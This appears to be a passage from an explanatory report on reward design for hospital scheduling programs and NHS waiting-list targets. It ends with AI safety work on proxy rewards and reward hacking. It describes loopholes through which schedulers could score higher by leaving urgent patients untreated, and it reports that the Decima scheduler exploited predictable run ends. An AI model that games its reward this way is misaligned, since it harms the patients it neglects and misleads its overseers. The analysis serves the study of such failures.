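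When the program picks patient $i$, it receives the reward

$$r = -c_i W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the time the patient has spent waiting during the visit and $c_i$ is a weight: 30 for level 1, 15 for level 2 and 1 for levels 3, 4 and 5. One minute of waiting at level 1 therefore costs as much as half an hour at level 3, while levels 3 and 5 cost the same. Lee and Lee chose the weights themselves and do not say how they arrived at the values. Because $W_i$ accumulates over the visit, a long wait for triage counts again at registration and at every later step.

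They tested the trained program and six hand-written rules on 50 simulated fortnights at each of four arrival rates. One of their measures is the percentage of level 1 and 2 patients who exceeded a time limit, defined as the average treatment time plus 60 minutes for level 1 or 180 minutes for level 2. The table gives this percentage for RL and four of the rules.

| Arrivals per hour | First come, first served | Shortest remaining treatment | Highest acuity, then earliest arrival | Acuity times waiting time | RL |
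| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 38.6 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 95.5 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 38.0 | 21.1 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 61.8 | 1.6 |

At the normal rate of seven arrivals an hour, RL hardly improved on a rule that multiplies waiting time by acuity weights. That rule performed poorly at higher rates, probably because less urgent patients had waited so long that they overtook urgent ones. Under its weights, a level 3 patient who has waited two days outranks a level 2 patient who has waited two and a half hours. RL kept the percentage below 2 throughout, and in the busiest scenario it discharged more level 1 and 2 patients than any rule. It also kept treating less urgent patients, whereas under the strict acuity rule, at the two highest rates, at most one of the 300 or more level 5 patients who arrived in a fortnight was treated.

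So the weights did protect urgent patients in this simulation, but two results are puzzling. At the two highest rates, level 1 and 2 patients waited about seven times as long under the strict acuity rule as under RL, although no rule puts them first more consistently. The RL program also considers how long treatments last, which may help, but Lee and Lee do not explain why the gap is so large. The strict rule still had the lower weighted average wait, probably because the average covers only patients who got through. If so, it leaves out most of the people whom that rule failed.

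### Patients the program never picks

The reward has a similar gap, because it charges for the whole wait only when the program picks the patient.

Suppose patient P has waited 120 minutes and patient Q has waited 10. Both are at level 3, and each needs one consultation with the only doctor, who is free now and will be free again in 30 minutes. The table gives the points the program loses under each order.

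| Conditions | P first | Q first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting, doctor sees both | 160 | 160 |
| Discount of 0.9999 per decision, 20 decisions apart | 159.9 | 159.7 |
| Discount of 0.99 per minute | 149.6 | 121.0 |
| Run ends before the second consultation | 120 | 10 |

Without discounting, the order makes no difference, just as under a plain count. Discounting such a charge rewards delay, as it would have in the heart-scan laboratory, so it favours seeing Q first. With the laboratory program's factor of 0.99 per minute, seeing Q first would have an advantage of almost 29 points. Lee and Lee use 0.9999, and their learning rule applies it once per decision. Their department needs roughly 40 decisions an hour at the normal arrival rate, so the advantage shrinks to about 0.2 points, far too little for a network to detect amid random arrivals. Putting off a single patient increases the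 discounted reward only after that patient has waited about ten days.

The end of a run matters far more. If the doctor has time for only one more consultation, leaving P unseen saves 110 points. Urgency weights can make this worse. Picking a level 1 patient who has waited 10 minutes subtracts 300 points from the reward, while picking a level 5 patient who has waited two hours subtracts 120. If there is time for only one more patient, picking the level 5 patient therefore gives the higher reward.

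The cluster scheduler Decima learned to exploit a predictable end to its training runs. Lee and Lee's program probably could not, because its state contains no clock and its learning rule, as printed, adds an estimate of future rewards even at the last step. But an overloaded department creates the same loophole without a clock. Triage and evaluation together take an average of 21 minutes of a doctor's time, so three doctors can handle at most 8.6 patients an hour. With ten arrivals an hour, at least 480 patients are still unfinished after two weeks, regardless of the order in which patients are seen. The program receives no penalty for patients it never picks, so it gains most by abandoning urgent patients who have already waited.

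The program did not behave this way in the tests. It had probably trained at seven arrivals an hour, where the doctors can keep up and the program can delay a penalty but not avoid it. It would be risky to use this reward to retrain the program in an overloaded department, as a hospital might well do to prepare for a bad winter. A count weighted by triage level would remove the loophole, because it penalizes every minute of waiting as it passes.

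### Charging only for time past a limit

For scans and planned operations, hospitals often express urgency as a limit on how long a patient should wait for an appointment, such as a week for one patient and a month for another. A reward can then penalise only the waiting time beyond each patient's limit.

*Dynamic Multipriority Patient Scheduling for a Diagnostic Resource* (Patrick, Puterman and Queyranne, 2008) studies this problem for a diagnostic facility in a public health system, where the manager's task is to meet wait-time targets at a reasonable cost. Patrick's thesis, *Dynamic patient scheduling for a diagnostic resource*, explains that this is difficult because staff must book lower-priority patients first while keeping room for urgent patients who haven't called yet.

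Suppose the next free appointments are in 3 days and in 10 days. A routine patient with a 28-day limit calls in the morning, and an urgent patient with a 7-day limit calls that afternoon. If staff give the routine patient the earlier appointment, the urgent patient waits 10 days, three days past the limit. If they book the routine patient for day 10, both patients are seen within their limits. The two waits add up to 13 days either way, so a reward based on total waiting is the same for both plans, while a penalty for lateness favors the second. Holding the early appointment is still risky, because it goes unused if no urgent patient calls.

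Patrick and colleagues modeled this as a Markov decision process, the same framework of states, actions and rewards that RL uses. It had too many states to solve exactly, so they used approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the long-run penalty of each state with a simpler formula. They tested the resulting booking policy in simulation.

*Timeslot allocation for waiting list control* (van der Vlugt, van Essen and colleagues, 2024) models one surgeon's patients at the Sint Maartenskliniek, an orthopaedic hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Several weeks ahead, the hospital must decide how many of the surgeon's timeslots to give to each type of appointment, such as first consultations, operations and follow-ups. Each type has its own queue and its own target waiting time.

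The state records how many patients in each queue have waited one period, two periods and so on, which is much more than a count of the queue. In every period, each untreated patient in queue $j$ who has waited $w$ periods adds a cost. Van der Vlugt and colleagues suggest

$$c_{j,w} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w < u_j \\ \omega_j\, w/u_j & \text{if } w \ge u_j \end{cases}$$

where $u_j$ is the queue's target and $\omega_j$ is a weight that the designer chooses. With equal weights and periods of a week, a patient who has waited eight weeks adds 4 points that week if the target is two weeks, 1.33 if it is six weeks and nothing if it is twelve. These costs keep arriving until the patient gets an appointment, so ignoring the longest waiter never saves anything.

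The model also gives a reward for each patient treated. A consultation can put a patient on the waiting list for surgery, where delays are penalized. Van der Vlugt and colleagues warn that if the reward for treatment is too low, the best policy may be to admit very few new patients, so that nobody already in the system waits too long. If it is too high, the best policy favors long waiting lists, because they ensure that somebody can fill every slot.

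In simulation, every method improved on the hospital's fixed allocation. The best was integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, applied to a version of the problem without randomness. It did better than the learning method, which estimates the value of each state from simulated experience. All the methods did worse the further ahead the hospital had to plan. For this surgeon, the best compromise was to fix 60% of the timeslots far in advance and allocate the rest six weeks ahead.

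### Operating rooms: an urgent patient can become a loss

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scheduler for six operating rooms over a ten-hour day. Each room is a separate agent, but all six use the same learned policy. When several rooms are free, they choose in turn, so no two can take the same patient. A room either stays idle or chooses one of eight types of surgery and takes the first patient in that queue. The state includes the time of day and summaries of each queue, such as its length and earliest reference time.

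Each simulated day starts with 55 elective patients, whose operations staff have planned in advance. Urgent patients arrive at random, about eight a day. On roughly 39% of days, five emergency patients also arrive together, as they might after a major traffic accident. When a room starts an operation, the program receives

$$u_k - c_k\,\omega^2$$

where $u_k$ is a credit for that type of surgery, $c_k$ sets how much delay matters, and $\omega$ is the delay in slots of six minutes. For urgent and emergency patients the delay runs from arrival, and for elective patients it runs from the planned start.

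The traffic-light reward of Raeis and Leon-Garcia also squared the delay, but it subtracted points while each car waited, whereas Liu and colleagues apply the penalty only when surgery starts. If a patient never gets an operation, the program receives neither the credit nor the penalty, so it scores higher by leaving a patient untreated once the penalty would exceed the credit. The table shows when that happens under Liu and colleagues' weights.

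| Patient | Credit | Delay weight | Wait after which surgery loses points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent, minor surgery | 8 | 0.004 | 4.5 hours |
| Urgent, moderate surgery | 12 | 0.004 | 5.5 hours |
| Urgent, long surgery | 30 | 0.004 | 8.7 hours |
| Emergency | 50 | 0.005 | 10 hours |

If an urgent patient who needs minor surgery has waited five hours, the program thus gets more reward for leaving the patient untreated than for operating. Starting the operation would also occupy a room that could otherwise earn another credit. The emergency threshold equals the length of the day, so it makes little difference, but the penalty for shorter emergency delays is weak, with a two-hour wait taking 2 points off a credit of 50.

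The credits depend on the length of the surgery, so a complex elective operation earns the same 50 points as an emergency. Only the delay weight reflects urgency, and it is just two and a half times as large for emergencies as for elective operations. Liu and colleagues based their simulation's parameters, including these weights, on private hospital data and consulting work. They say hospitals should design the weights with the people affected.

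They tested the policy on 500 simulated days against six hand-written rules. Over all days, the policy had the highest average reward, 773 points, and the next best had 759. On days with an emergency, one of the hand-written rules had the highest average. The table shows results for the learned policy and three of the rules on those days. "Non-elective" covers both urgent and emergency patients.

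| Policy | Reward | Non-elective patients treated | Non-elective patients left untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elective patients first, longest surgery first | 838 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Learned policy | 814 | 11.8 | 1.0 |
| Non-elective patients first, longest surgery first | 781 | 12.3 | 0.6 |
| Planned schedule, with non-elective patients as soon as a room is free | 777 | 12.4 | 0.4 |

The policy with the highest reward left more than half of the urgent and emergency patients without surgery. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it sacrificed these patients, and they cite the learned policy's better balance as an advantage. But on those days, a policy could earn a higher reward without that balance. Overtime also barely affects the scores. The elective-first rule averaged more than 13 room-hours of overtime per emergency day, for a total penalty of less than one point.

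If the reward subtracted just 4 points (half the credit for a minor operation) for each non-elective patient left untreated, the ranking would reverse and the learned policy would score higher than the elective-first rule.

The published results don't show whether the most urgent patients waited less. Liu and colleagues report the numbers of elective and non-elective operations separately, but give only one average delay for all patients. They measure delay as the difference from the planned time in either direction, so an elective operation that started early counts toward the same average as an emergency patient's two-hour wait.

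### Letting health loss set the weights

*Operating Room Scheduling* (De Jong, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, accounts more carefully for patients left off the schedule. It plans elective surgery with integer linear programming instead of RL, using data from Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital. Every patient on the waiting list adds to the total that the program minimizes, including those who get no date in the current plan. De Jong assumes that those patients wait at least until the next plan.

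The model measures the harm of waiting as estimated health lost per day, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The estimates build on earlier research that combined survival and quality of life before and after surgery. The treating doctor also sets a maximum acceptable wait for each patient, and the model adds a penalty for exceeding it.

For patient $p$, the cost of a total wait of $w$ days is

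$$h_p\,w + g\,\frac{\max(0,\; w - m_p)}{m_p}$$

where $h_p$ is the health loss per day, $m_p$ is the doctor's limit and $g$ sets the size of the penalty. No schedule can change the days a patient has already waited, so these affect the choice only through the limit. Before the limit, another day costs $h_p$. After it, another day costs $h_p + g/m_p$, which means that the surcharge is three times as large for a 30-day limit as for a 90-day one.

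Both measures of urgency have a medical basis, unlike the 30 and 15 in Lee and Lee's reward. The modeller still has to choose how to weigh them against each other, and de Jong tests how the schedule changes with different values of $g$. A third version of the model minimises the largest health loss of any one patient, which protects whoever is worst off but somewhat increases the total loss.

### Longest waits in the state, priority outside the reward

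In *Behavior-aware deep reinforcement learning for multi-objective outpatient scheduling optimization*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their program more information than the length of the queue. For each of six outpatient departments, the state includes the number of patients waiting and the average and 90th percentile of their waits. It also includes the priority class of the patient under consideration and the wait that this patient expects. They fitted their simulator to about 1.05 million visits to a hospital in eastern China.

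The reward combines three scores, for idle consulting rooms, patient satisfaction and overloaded doctors. Wan and colleagues gave them starting weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which the training procedure then adjusts. None of the scores includes priority. Instead, a separate constraint requires that higher-priority patients wait no longer than lower-priority ones in the same department. The simulator applies it by ordering the queues, although the program can also adjust priorities as one of its actions. If the ordering works, it may protect urgent patients better than a weight in the reward would, but the program still learns nothing about urgency from the reward.

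The satisfaction score draws on prospect theory, an account in psychology of how people judge gains and losses against what they expected. A patient who waits $w$ minutes and expected to wait $w_{\text{ref}}$ contributes

$$-2.25\,(w - w_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$$

when the wait is longer than expected, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The factor of 2.25 makes a disappointing wait count for more than a pleasant surprise. But an exponent below 1 also makes each further minute count for less than the one before. With $\beta$ at 0.5, two patients who each wait 16 minutes too long cost 18 points between them. If one of them waits 32 minutes too long and the other exactly as long as expected, the cost is only 12.7. Unlike squared waits, this score therefore favours loading a delay onto one person.

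Patients contribute to this score only when they complete a service. In the simulation, people who have waited too long may give up and leave, and the score then omits their dissatisfaction. The program also receives a bonus when average dissatisfaction among the people still waiting falls. This gives it some feedback before anyone completes a service, but the average can also fall because the most dissatisfied patient has left.

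The program does not seem to have exploited either weakness. Patients waited an average of 19.6 minutes, compared with 25.1 under the same type of learning algorithm without the behavioural additions and 42.7 under first come, first served. The longest waits were 64.8, 82.4 and 127.3 minutes respectively. The share of patients who missed their appointment or gave up waiting was 9.8%, compared with 13.2% under the standard algorithm.

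It is harder to tell which part of the design caused the improvement. Wan and colleagues trained a version with a plain linear penalty for waiting, and its average wait rose to 22.4 minutes, but they did not report its longest waits. They also did not break down any of the waits by priority class, so the effect on urgent patients is unknown.

### A scheduler for filled slots

Some recent hospital schedulers leave both waiting and urgency out of the reward. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) addresses missed appointments. For each request, its program can book one patient into a slot, book a second into the same slot, or refuse when no slot is available. The program receives each patient's chance of not turning up, which a separate model estimates from records such as age, past attendance and the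 reason for the visit.

The reward has three parts. The first is highest when exactly one patient attends a slot. The second penalises slots where two patients turn up, and the third favours slots where expected attendance is close to one. The program receives estimates of these scores at booking and the actual results on the day. Amalina and An trained ten policies with different preset weights so a clinic could choose the balance it prefers.

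The system did well on its own measure, the share of slots in which exactly one patient attended. In simulations based on appointment records from a healthcare provider in the Middle East, nine of the ten policies reached 76 to 79%. Booking one patient per slot reached 64%, and rules that double-booked when the risk of absence exceeded a fixed level reached 68 to 71%. The tenth policy, trained only to avoid two patients attending the same slot, reached just under 64%.

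When both patients turn up, one has to wait or the doctor has to rush, but the simulation models attendance but not waiting. The penalty is the same whether the second patient comes for a routine check or with worrying new symptoms. Because the program mostly double-books patients with a high predicted risk of absence, an urgent patient with a poor attendance record is more likely to share a slot than a routine patient who always turns up.

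## NHS waiting lists: when people are judged by the size of the queue

Hospital managers in England have worked under a target much like a reward that counts only queue length. Before the 1997 general election, the Labour Party pledged to cut the National Health Service (NHS) inpatient waiting list by 100,000 within one Parliament. The list covered patients whom a consultant (a senior hospital doctor) had put forward for an operation or another planned admission. Each patient counted as one, whether they were waiting for a hip replacement or the removal of a tumour, and whether they had waited a week or a year.

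### The list shrank while year-long waits grew

The list peaked at 1,298,000 in 1998. By March 2000 it had fallen to 1,037,000, and the government had met its pledge. *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how the government did this. The health department gave hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, an extra £737 million over three years. Each trust agreed a target for the size of its list with the local health authority. Trusts spent the money mainly on extra clinics and operating sessions, and on checking whether people still needed to be on the list.

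Over the same period, the number of people who had waited more than a year for admission rose from 30,000 in March 1997 to 42,000 in March 2001. These long waits had built up just below the 18-month maximum allowed by the Patients' Charter, an earlier set of government promises, and only 217 of the 42,000 had waited longer than that.

The previous government's policy had produced the opposite pattern. It began a drive against waiting in 1986, and the list was longer when the drive ended eight years later. But by September 1992 almost nobody had waited more than two years, and by June 1996 almost nobody had waited more than 18 months. A history appended to the audit report links the fall in long waits to the Charter, which set limits on how long patients waited but not on how many were waiting. In both periods the measure with a target improved and the other got worse, but budgets and demand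 also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the targets.

The inpatient list also left out the first part of the wait. Patients joined it only after seeing a consultant and having any tests they needed, so a delay in the clinic kept them off the list for longer. The number waiting more than 13 weeks for a first clinic appointment kept rising until March 1999, when it was about 456,000, although the inpatient list had already started to fall. Both numbers fell over the next two years. The National Audit Office doesn't suggest that trusts slowed their clinics on purpose.

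### Routine patients ahead of urgent ones

NHS policy is that surgeons should treat patients in order of clinical priority and use waiting time only to choose between patients of equal priority. To find out whether targets interfered with this, the National Audit Office sent a questionnaire to 627 consultants in urology, orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat surgery at 100 trusts, and 558 replied. Of these, 52% thought that in 1999–2000 working to meet waiting list targets had meant treating patients in a different order from their clinical priority. Twenty per cent said this had happened frequently. Among those who had changed the order, 80% said that deferring treatment had made the patient's condition worse.

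In one example, surgeons reversed vasectomies while patients waited for bladder tumour surgery, because the vasectomy patients had been waiting nearly 18 months. In another, one non-urgent sinus patient displaced urgent cases three times.

These examples suggest that consultants changed the order of treatment mainly because less urgent patients were approaching the 18-month limit, not because of the size of the list. The survey is therefore better evidence about time limits than about targets for the number of people waiting. A target of that second kind would instead favour quick operations, as in the clinic that left its urgent patient until last. The National Audit Office noted that trusts could shorten their lists by setting aside whole sessions for minor procedures, and thought this might be good practice. It gave no figure for how often such sessions delayed urgent patients.

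The survey recorded consultants' opinions, and nobody checked them against the order in which patients had surgery. Chief executives could read their own consultants' replies, which may have kept some consultants quiet. Others may have used the survey to complain about targets they disliked.

Some reordering is also desirable. The National Audit Office mentions the argument that under strict clinical priority, some routine patients would never get treated. The strict acuity rule in Lee and Lee's simulation came close to this outcome.

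Nearly half of the consultants did not report reordering patients because of targets. The list-size target did not account for urgency, but consultants still had a professional duty to put urgent patients first. A program trained on a count has no such duty.

### Changing the list instead of the queue

Trusts kept their own waiting lists, so hospital staff could also change the number of people on them without treating anyone. The schedulers in the earlier sections could not do this. The heart-scan program, for example, could shorten its queue only by sending patients in for scans, because the simulator counted the patients waiting.

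Many of these changes were legitimate. Forty-six per cent of the chief executives who answered a separate survey had redefined how they counted inpatients during 1999–2000, and in 88% of those cases the list got shorter. The reason was often medical, such as moving a procedure from day surgery to an outpatient clinic. National rules also left some people out. A patient who needed cataract operations on both eyes normally counted only while waiting for the first. Another 77,000 patients were suspended from the list in March 2001 because they were temporarily unavailable, for reasons such as a holiday, a pregnancy or the need to lose weight before surgery. Forty-eight trusts had no suspensions, while five had suspension rates over 30%.

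Trusts also checked their lists, which the NHS calls validation. Staff contact patients to ask whether they still expect treatment, and remove those who have died, moved away or changed their minds. Trusts typically removed or suspended 5 to 15% of patients in each round, and up to half in a first round. The National Audit Office concluded that the published list was probably too long, because many trusts didn't check often enough. But trusts could also make mistakes when checking. Some began removing people after one unanswered letter, whereas others sent three.

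The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* (December 2001) covers nine trusts that had altered their lists improperly. According to Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001), the changes affected about 6,000 patients, and the auditors called them "a major breach of public trust". The changes ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

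Staff changed the measurement itself, which is a more direct failure than the one Goodhart's law usually brings to mind. The pledge can't explain all of it. A list of dates in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, shows that the adjustments at St Bartholomew's and The London began in 1996, the year before the election. The auditors visited 50 trusts for their first report and found no sign of improper adjustments at most of them.

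### From the size of the list to a time limit

By then the government was already changing the target. Its NHS Plan of July 2000 promised to cut the maximum inpatient wait from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, and the maximum wait for a first clinic appointment from six months to three. A single limit of 18 weeks followed in 2008, measured from the family doctor's referral to the start of treatment, so it included time spent waiting for clinics and tests.

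At first, the NHS had to start treatment within 18 weeks for 90% of patients admitted to hospital and 95% of those treated without admission. In 2012 the government added a third target, that 92% of the people still waiting must have waited less than 18 weeks.

The first two measures counted only patients whose waits ended that month. If a hospital admitted 100 patients, no more than ten could have already passed the limit. Admitting an eleventh would breach the standard, while leaving that patient on the list would not lower either score. Hospitals with the largest backlogs therefore had the most to lose by clearing them. In 2015 NHS England, which runs the service, dropped both measures on the advice of its medical director, Bruce Keogh, and kept the third.

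The remaining measure rewards hospitals for treating people who have waited past the limit, but it also has side effects. The table shows how different events change the score of a hospital with 1,000 people waiting, 650 of them for less than 18 weeks.

| Event | People on the list | Share under 18 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1,000 | 65.0% |
| Treat ten people who have waited 19 weeks | 990 | 65.7% |
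| Treat ten people who have waited 60 weeks | 990 | 65.7% |
| Treat ten urgent patients who have waited 2 weeks | 990 | 64.6% |
| Delete ten entries over 18 weeks | 990 | 65.7% |
| Receive ten new referrals | 1,010 | 65.3% |

The NHS score counts someone who has waited 60 weeks the same as someone who has waited 19. The waiting-list model for the Sint Maartenskliniek avoids this because its penalty keeps rising after the target has passed. Treating urgent patients promptly lowers the NHS score because it takes people with short waits off the list. Hospitals still treat them promptly, partly because doctors put urgent patients first and partly because suspected cancer has separate targets.

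The table also shows that the length of the list is a poor guide to performance against the 18-week limit. The Institute for Fiscal Studies compares three months in which the list was about the same size. The share of patients who had waited less than 18 weeks was 59% in September 2007, 90% in July 2017 and 71% in April 2020.

A threshold does not reward shortening waits that are already below it. *Half of ICBs delaying patient care* (Dean, 2026) reports that 17 of the 36 boards that plan local NHS services had imposed minimum waits of 12 to 16 weeks on procedures such as hip, knee and cataract surgery. They did so to manage tight budgets, and there is no evidence that they chose these periods with the 18-week limit in mind. But a patient treated at the end of a 16-week minimum wait does not count as a breach, however much pain they were in while waiting.

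### Evidence that time limits helped

Waits fell sharply under the 18-week standard. At the end of January 2008, 306,034 people in England had waited more than a year, and 39% of those on the list had waited more than 18 weeks. Findlay (2014) points out in *The NAO report on NHS waiting times for elective care in England* that six years later only a few hundred people had waited more than a year, and 6% of the list had waited more than 18 weeks. He was responding to the National Audit Office's *NHS waiting times elective care England*, which had found errors and inconsistencies in how trusts recorded waits. Those errors would have to be enormous to account for a fall of that size. Separating the effect of the targets from that of the extra money the NHS received in those years is harder.

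In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) tried to isolate the effect of the earlier targets by comparing England with a part of the United Kingdom that did not have the same regime. They found that the targets shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care, and that patients did not leave hospital in worse health. These findings are evidence against widespread harm, but they don't settle the consultants' complaint, because patients' health on leaving hospital doesn't show whether urgent patients waited behind routine ones.

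In 2001 the health department thought that trusts could meet time limits without distorting priorities once the NHS had more staff and money. It also thought many consultants could shorten their longest waits just by managing their lists better. Both claims are plausible, since an urgent patient and a patient near the limit compete only when there aren't enough operating sessions for both.

A crude time limit can distort medical decisions and still do more good than harm. Emergency departments, for example, are supposed to admit, transfer or discharge each patient within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that this limit shortened the waits of affected patients by about 20 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital, which raised costs. Yet mortality fell by 14%, and the evidence suggested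 that this was because of the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

The four-hour limit does not help patients who have already waited longer than that. In March 2026 the NHS was trying to cut the share of patients waiting more than four hours to 22%. The Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026) warned that this effort should not draw attention away from the tens of thousands of people each month who waited more than 12 hours.

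### £33 for each extra removal

Turner (2026) reports in *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* that the waiting list for planned care in England stood at 7.37 million in August 2026, after a second monthly rise. The list counts pathways, roughly one per referral, so the number of people waiting is smaller. Kirby (2026) reports in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* that about 65% of waits were under 18 weeks, up from 59% at the end of 2024. The government has promised to return this figure to 92% by March 2029. Kirby cites a projection by the Health Foundation, a think tank, that on recent trends it will take 35 weeks, not 18, to treat 92% of patients.

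The 65% was an interim target for March 2026, and the NHS only just met it in time. The Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) calculated that 70% of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months. It credited a late push by staff and £120 million of short-term funding. But experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of entries that had left the list without a reported reason.

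Statisticians calculate these unreported removals as a remainder:

$$\text{unreported removals} = \text{opening list} + \text{new pathways} - \text{completed pathways} - \text{closing list}$$

Unreported removals are numerous enough to determine whether the list grows or shrinks. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that the NHS completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new ones in May 2025. On those figures alone, the list should have been growing, but it had been level or falling since September 2023. Unreported removals averaged about 245,000 a month in the two years to March 2025.

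NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that many of these removals are completed pathways that hospitals recorded too late for the monthly return. Others are duplicates, or patients who missed a first appointment, so not all of them are people struck off to improve the figures. The annual total isn't unusual either. There were 3.18 million unreported removals in 2025–26, according to the written parliamentary answer *NHS* (2026). That is about 265,000 a month and 15% of all removals, compared with an average of 281,000 a month and 17% before the pandemic. The record month just before a deadline is more suspicious, although a burst of honest checking would produce the same spike.

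NHS England also looked at what had happened to the patients. Where hospitals had recorded a reason, 49% of unreported removals in 2025 were patients who had started treatment, almost the same as the 50% among completed pathways. But hospitals had recorded a reason for only 113,000 cases, which may not be typical. In a broader check against hospital records, at least 73% of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. That care was not necessarily the treatment the patient was waiting for.

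Ministers have made the figures sound better than they are. In Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, the health department says more than 85% of removals result from direct care. That is roughly the share of completed pathways, and a pathway also counts as complete if the patient dies, declines treatment or goes back to the family doctor. The written answer *Hospitals* (2026) gives 667,893 removals for reasons other than treatment in July 2024. The department argues more convincingly that hospitals were completing 55,000 more pathways a month than before, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500.

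Even that second number is hard to check, because the department has told Parliament that it doesn't centrally hold the number of pathways removed through validation. The department does know how much it paid trusts. Under a scheme described in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Surgery* (2026), trusts receive £33 for each additional clock stop (the recorded end of a wait) above an agreed baseline. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex to a letter from the Conservative shadow health secretary, quotes a ministerial answer that puts the payments at £32.5 million for 2025–26. If all of that was paid at the £33 rate, it covered about 986,000 clock stops. The government had not estimated whether the first round, in spring 2025, was value for money.

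*Trust given £460k for slashing waiting lists* reports that Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital Trust removed 14,148 entries from its waiting list and received about £460,000. Its deputy chief executive said that a change of computer system had left errors that inflated the list. Deleting such an entry harms nobody, because nobody was waiting, and staff stop sending appointments to people who don't need them. If staff delete the entry of someone who still needs a knee operation, the list falls by the same amount and the trust can earn the same £33, but the patient is still waiting and is no longer counted.

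National guidance is meant to prevent wrongful removals. A clinician has to agree before a trust sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and both patient and doctor should get a letter. These duties give staff a reason to refuse wrongful removals, which the payment does not. Whether they are enough is unknown, because the government has not published how many patients received a letter or how many later went back on the list. The Office for Statistics Regulation has found that the waiting list figures meet its professional code but don't fully show why the list changes. NHS England planned to study the reasons for unreported removals in detail in summer and autumn 2026. To separate corrections from wrongful removals, it would need to follow the people taken off the list and count how many had to be referred again for the same problem.

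## Why optimisation neglects what the reward omits

The trusts that shortened their waiting lists and the programs that shortened simulated queues had much the same problem. Each had a limited resource, such as operating time or green-light time, and a score that covered only part of what people wanted from it. AI safety researchers have studied this problem in general terms. Their results explain much about which systems neglected urgent or long-waiting cases, and show that the neglect isn't inevitable.

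### A clinic with one unnamed attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so past some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as it can.

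The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to improve one the reward counts, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have converged.

A clinic fits the model if more patients are waiting than it can examine. Suppose its one machine runs for eight hours a day, urgent examinations take 60 minutes and routine ones take 20. Let $n$ be the number of patients examined in a day and $u$ the number of those who are urgent. An urgent patient takes up the time of three routine patients, so

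$$n + 2u \le 24$$

A reward based only on queue length covers $n$, the number of patients examined, because each examination takes one person out of the queue. It doesn't cover $u$, the number of urgent patients examined. The clinic can reach the highest possible $n$, 24, only when $u$ is zero. Examining four urgent patients would reduce $n$ to 16.

If urgent examinations also took 20 minutes, the limit would be $n \le 24$ regardless of $u$. Passing over an urgent patient would then free no extra time, so the theorem would not apply.

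An attribute can fall to its minimum without disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, the first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition, because further gains in the included attributes become worth less compared with what they use up.

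In a queue, the floor corresponds to the longest wait the system allows. Closing time sets that limit in the heart-scan laboratory, but a computing cluster has no such limit.

The model also suggests two ways to avoid this problem. If the machine can't alter the unnamed attributes, every gain in the score is a real gain, given a suitable proxy. In the clinic, if $u$ were fixed at four, the program could raise $n$ only to 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything that matters. They also show that a person can make steady gains by revising the proxy so that it always names whatever matters most at the moment, provided the machine doesn't waste resources or change things faster than the person can react.

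Economists already had a similar result for employees. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift their effort away from those that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI systems with a fixed budget of effort. In their model, an agent behaves as if each quality of its work had the weight

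$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,w \;\text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda)\,w \;\text{ if not}$$

where $w$ is the quality's true weight, $r$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the degree to which the reward, as opposed to the real goal, drives behaviour. They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they would under the ideal division, and normally get less.

Suppose two qualities matter equally and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, but the reward counts only one of them, at its true weight. The unmeasured quality then gets 20% of the effort when $\lambda$ is one half and none when $\lambda$ is 1. NHS consultants, who had a professional duty as well as targets, were presumably somewhere in between. A program that learned all its behaviour from the reward is at 1, just outside the range that Wang and Huang consider.

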